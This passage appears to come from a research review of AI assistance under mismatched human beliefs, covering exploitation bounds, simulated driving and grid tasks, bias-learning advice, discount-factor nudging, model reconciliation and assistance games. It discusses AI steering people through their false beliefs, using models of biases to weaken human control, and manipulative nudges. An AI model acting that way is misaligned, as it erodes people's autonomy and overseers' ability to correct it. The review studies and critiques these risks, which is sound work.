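2‖T* − T_H‖₁ / (1 − γ)²

compared with the ideal. The norm adds up the differences between the true and believed probabilities of the next states, for the state and actions where this sum is largest. This is the formula in the published paper. Dimitrakakis and colleagues have an extra factor of γ in the numerator in another copy, which gives a slightly lower limit. The lower limit is also valid, because the first reward comes before any transition.

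Either limit is very loose. Dimitrakakis and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 in their simulations, and at that value the published formula multiplies the difference in beliefs by 800. Accident chances of 0.10 and 0.01 differ by 0.18 on this measure, which gives a limit of 144, although the total reward cannot exceed 20. The formula is useful only if the two chances differ by less than 0.0125. One reviewer of the paper complained that it was hard to tell whether the bounds were non-trivial.

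A second bound depends on how far the person's response differs from the ideal one, and on how much that response affects what happens. The bound is zero if a false belief doesn't change what the person does. The analysis also shows that the AI has the most room to steer when its actions affect the world more than the person thinks they do, because it can then change its policy a lot before the person changes theirs.

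Finding the best policy to commit to is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The proof shows that any two-player game with different rewards for each player can be rewritten as one with shared rewards and different beliefs. The best commitment was already known to be hard to find in games with different rewards.

Solving the Bellman equation, the usual shortcut, fails too, because the person's current choice depends on what the AI will do later. Suppose a driver will accept the fast lane only if the AI promises to take a slow exit at the end of the road. The AI then has a reason to take the slow exit, because the promise gets the driver to accept the fast lane. But if a trip starts just before the exit, the AI has no reason to go slowly there. The best action at the exit therefore depends on where the trip started, so there may be no fixed rule from states to actions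 that is best from every starting point.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues therefore use an approximate method, backward induction, which starts at the last step and works towards the first:

1. In each state, take each action the human could choose, and find the AI's action probabilities that give the highest true value while making that action the best one in the human's eyes.
2. Keep the option with the highest true value.
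3. Record what the state is worth under the AI's model and under the human's, and move one step back.

The AI can sometimes get a higher average reward by randomising, because the human has to respond before seeing the AI's action at that step. In the three-lane example, the AI could take the fast lane on 7 per cent of trips and the middle lane on the rest. The driver would still not find it worth taking over, and the average reward would rise from 7.73 to 7.83.

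The method chooses the later steps before the earlier ones, so its plan would never include the promise about the exit. Another reviewer pointed out that there is no guarantee of how close its answer is to the best one.

The simulations covered 100 steps. In one task, set on a highway with several lanes, the human overestimated the chance of an accident by a factor of up to 50. In the other, an agent on a 5-by-5 grid had to collect food and keep a shelter from collapsing, and the human overestimated how often moves go wrong, especially diagonal ones. In both tasks, the human could override the AI but incurred a penalty for doing so.

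An AI that planned with the human's true model did considerably better than the naive AI. When the penalty for overriding was small, the naive AI also did worse than an AI that adopted the human's errors. Both AIs ended up following the human's plan, but the human had to enforce it on the naive AI and incurred a penalty for every override. The same happens in the two-lane example, where the naive AI earns a reward of 5 and an AI that shares the driver's mistake earns 6. When the penalty was large, people tolerated more from the AI before overriding it, and the naive AI came close to the ideal result.

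No real people took part, and the AI was given the human's exact model. *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), an earlier preprint on the same problem, reports that the AI's beliefs about the human don't have to be accurate for it to help. This fits the lane example, where the AI needs to know which lanes the driver will tolerate. Its estimate of how likely the driver thinks an accident is can be wrong, as long as it leads to the same answer about the lanes.

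### Planning when the person's parameters are unknown

In practice the AI has to learn about the person while it is helping them. Four methods do this in different ways:

| Method | What the AI doesn't know about the person | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Çelikok and colleagues | Their errors or impatience, and their cost of overriding | Propose an action that the person can override |
| De Peuter and Kaski | Their reward function and biases | Recommend an action |
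| Kleine Büning and colleagues | Their reward function and how random their choices are | Choose a policy that changes what the person's actions lead to |
| Nofshin and colleagues | Their rewards, discount factor and transition probabilities | Temporarily change how the person weighs costs or the future |

The results for all four come from simulated people.

Çelikok and colleagues model someone who expects the AI to agree with them from the next step on. This person overrides an action only if they think it loses more than the penalty for overriding it. The AI keeps a weighted set of possible models of the person and drops those that the person's responses contradict.

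One test adapts Evans and colleagues' example of the tempting doughnut shop, with an AI driving a person to a vegan restaurant. If the person's penalty for overriding the AI is 0.2 or less, they always take over and stop for a doughnut. If it is 0.4 or more, they let the AI drive straight past the shop. Between those values, they override the direct route but accept a detour that avoids the shop and takes two more steps. The AI discovers this by trying the direct route first.

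They also used the food-and-shelter task, this time without telling the AI how wrong the person was or the penalty an override carried for that person. The AI worked out both in about 10 of the 100 steps, and did better than both a naive AI and the person alone.

They then swapped the two models, so that the person was right and the AI was wrong. The naive AI did very badly because the person kept overriding it. The learning AI soon did about as well as the person. It received a penalty of 0.2 for each override and learned which actions would avoid one, so it could behave well without discovering that its model of the world was wrong. This protection depends on the person noticing the AI's errors and finding it worth the effort to step in, and someone with a high override cost would let a mistaken AI carry on.

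In De Peuter and Kaski's advice method, the simulated person first picks an action, then compares it with the AI's recommendation. The more they expect to gain by switching, the more likely they are to switch. The AI plans its advice partly to learn about the person, and it learns more from advice that different kinds of people would respond to differently.

In one task, the person had to decide how much of three products to make. Simulated managers systematically over- or underestimated demand, and the AI knew neither their bias nor their costs and profits. Average total rewards were as follows:

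| Form of help | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Watch the manager first, then take over | 165.6 |
| Take over, but hand back control when unsure | 163.1 |
| Advice only | 185.5 |
| Advice, with the option of acting directly | 175.0 |
| Take over, knowing the true rewards | 187.6 |

An AI that gave advice did almost as well as one that knew the rewards and made every decision. De Peuter and Kaski say this is largely because people can ignore bad advice, whereas a bad decision by an AI in control takes effect.

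In a second task, planning a day trip, some people refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Advice beat the alternatives once the person had made 18 choices. An AI that could also change the plan directly needed only 8 choices, partly because it could add sights the person would have refused to consider. De Peuter and Kaski warn that an AI with an accurate model of someone's biases could use it to weaken that person's control. They didn't test what happens if the model of how people respond to advice is wrong.

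Just recommending the fast lane would achieve little. The mistaken driver and the fearful driver both think the fast lane would lose them 5.1, so both would nearly always refuse, and the refusal would not show the AI which kind of driver it was working with.

Kleine Büning and colleagues choose the AI's policy so that the person's response reveals more about their rewards. They prove that if the AI can give the person's actions any effects, the person's optimal response to one well-chosen policy identifies the reward function, apart from its scale and a constant. The result applies to rewards that depend only on the state. Few AIs have that much power, so the researchers use an algorithm that, in each episode, picks a reward function that fits everything seen so far, acts on it, and discards it if the person's response doesn't fit.

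They tested this in a maze with three hidden rewards, where the AI again controlled the doors. After a few episodes, the AI cooperated much better than one that had only seen the person respond to its first policy. More data from the same maze helped less than a new maze did. But like the other methods that vary the environment, this one relies on the AI knowing what the person believes.

### Changing how the person decides

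In behaviour model reinforcement learning, the AI acts on the person's decision process. In Nofshin and colleagues' physical therapy example, the AI can raise the person's discount factor for one step, for instance by asking them to imagine a future event as if it were happening now. It can also make the effort less burdensome, perhaps with a badge or a message.

Suppose each therapy session costs someone 2, and full recovery is worth 10 at the step after the last session. Their discount factor is 0.5, the AI can raise it to 0.7 for one step, and giving up is worth 0. The table shows what carrying on is worth to them:

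| Sessions left | At 0.5 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −2.25 | −0.95 |

With one session left, the person needs no help to attend. With two left, they attend only if the AI intervenes, and with three left, they don't attend even then. Nofshin and colleagues prove that in their simple model, where progress runs along a single line, the best AI policy always has these three stages, though some can be empty. They also prove that many models more complicated than this one lead to the same AI policies. The AI can therefore often plan with the simple model, which is useful because it may have only tens or hundreds of interactions before the person loses interest.

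The experiments simulated 200 people for 15 episodes each, and the reported results cover those whom an AI with full knowledge could help. When the people fitted the simple model, the AI learned what to do faster with this method than with any of the alternatives. In 12 further tests, the people departed from the model in ways the theory doesn't cover, such as random changes in motivation. The method did best in 9 of these tests when the departures were small, but its advantage often disappeared when they were large. If the burden of the task varied a lot from step to step, even an AI that knew everything about the person struggled.

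Nofshin and colleagues say that psychologists have not verified their model and that user studies should come next. They would allow such interventions only for people who already have a long-term goal, and would not let the AI change that goal. This rules out the most obvious kind of manipulation. But an AI that raises someone's discount factor still decides which of their conflicting wishes should take priority, and a patient who skips therapy may have a good reason that isn't in the model.

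### Explaining instead of steering

The AI could also tell the driver that the accident chance is 0.01. If they believe it, the mistaken driver will switch to the fast lane and the fearful driver will stay in the slow one. The AI doesn't need to know which driver it has, because each combines the figure with how bad they consider an accident. If the two drivers are equally likely, this gains about 1.5 per trip on average, and the fearful driver loses nothing.

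Steering has neither advantage, because the AI that uses the middle lane makes a fearful driver worse off without asking and leaves a mistaken driver unaware of the mistake. The driver also has no chance to object that the AI's figure is the wrong one.

However, people may not believe an explanation. A driver who averages the AI's figure with their own gets 0.055, still above the 0.044 at which they would change lanes. Çelikok and colleagues cite experiments by Elmalech and colleagues (2015) in which people sometimes did better with imperfect advice than with the best advice, because they found the best advice too hard to accept.

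Showing people evidence can also take too long. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that has to collect good rocks. The AI knows that the rover's sensor works well from a distance, but the person thinks it is almost useless and insists on driving up to every rock. If the person thinks a reading is right 55 per cent of the time, it takes 15 good readings in a row to make them 95 per cent sure that a rock is good. Driving to the rock might be quicker than taking that many readings, so the AI may have to accept the person's plan, even though it is slower than trusting the sensor.

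In AI planning, model reconciliation means that an AI explains the differences between its model and a person's. Early methods assumed that the AI already knew the person's whole model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the part relevant to the person's question. The robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. When someone asks why it can't do something, a language model compares the question with the robot's records of known objects, objects in view and possible actions, and explains the first difference it finds.

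The person can also correct the robot. If the robot says it can't use the microwave because the door is closed, the person can reply that the door is open, and the robot changes its record. This directly addresses the worry that the AI's model may be wrong, although the robot accepts whatever the person says. If both might be wrong, the robot would have to weigh the person's statement against its own evidence.

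The team tested the system on 40 recorded situations, three times each. It correctly explained every case in which an object was missing from the robot's records. It was right in 79 per cent of cases where a condition for an action wasn't met, and in 78 per cent of cases where it had to suggest how to find a missing object. Some errors came from odd names in the robot's database, such as a product name for a kitchen cabinet. A list of translations for such names raised the 79 per cent to 92. A language model that saw only the camera image did much worse on all of these tasks.

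The experimenters also tried the system on the real robot, but they have not yet tested it with its intended users. The system deals with facts such as whether a door is open or whether the robot can cut an apple. Explaining to someone that an accident is ten times less likely than they think is a different task, and they may find that claim harder to check.

### When the person acts in order to teach

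So far the person has acted as if the AI were not trying to learn from them. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game, the person can give hints, like the cook who picks a tomato first to show that they want soup. The best strategies for the pair usually take too long to compute, because the AI has to plan over all the beliefs it might later hold.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, from July 2026, shows what a robot can miss if it ignores hints, and identifies a group of problems with an easy solution. In its example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a small tower, and each has one block left to place. One possible design, called "side", needs both blocks at the side, while another, called "mixed", needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

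Suppose the robot initially gives the side design a probability of 0.2. Someone who wants it will place their block at the side. Someone who wants the mixed design has no reason to prefer either place, so they put their block at the side half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the robot's probability for the side design is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The robot therefore puts its own block on top and completes the wrong design. The person could not have prevented this, because if they had placed their block on top, the robot would have put its block at the side. The result is the same however rational the robot thinks the person is. The paper calls this limit an inference ceiling, which prevents the person from getting the side design whenever the initial probability is below one third.

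Now suppose the person thinks about how such a robot would respond, and allows for its occasional mistakes. If they want the mixed design, starting with a block on top is slightly better because it leaves the robot in no doubt, while a block at the side might lead it to add another one there. People who want the mixed design will therefore start on top. A robot that expects this can conclude from a block at the side that the person wants the side design, and the probability it assigns to that design rises from 0.2 to nearly 1.

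The hint doesn't reduce performance, because both places were equally good for the mixed design. The paper proves that if every goal has its own signal of this kind, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible strategies for the whole task. The computation grows only in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

The proof assumes almost perfectly rational players, and the only test, this block-building example, involved no real people. Earlier researchers had worried that a robot that looks for hints will go wrong if the person isn't giving any. The paper replies that such a robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result.

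The example shows that the worry is still justified. In it, 80 per cent of people want the mixed design. If people don't give hints, half of those start at the side, so the robot that looks for hints builds the wrong design 40 per cent of the time. The robot that doesn't look for hints is wrong only for the 20 per cent who want the side design. Looking for hints is better only if more than half of people give them.

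An assistance game also gives the person and the robot the same transition probabilities, so the robot has only the goal to learn. A driver who is wrong about the chance of an accident could use hints to show how much they dislike accidents, but couldn't hint at the error because they don't know about it. If they noticed the AI considering the fast lane, they would probably use their hints to keep it in the slow one.
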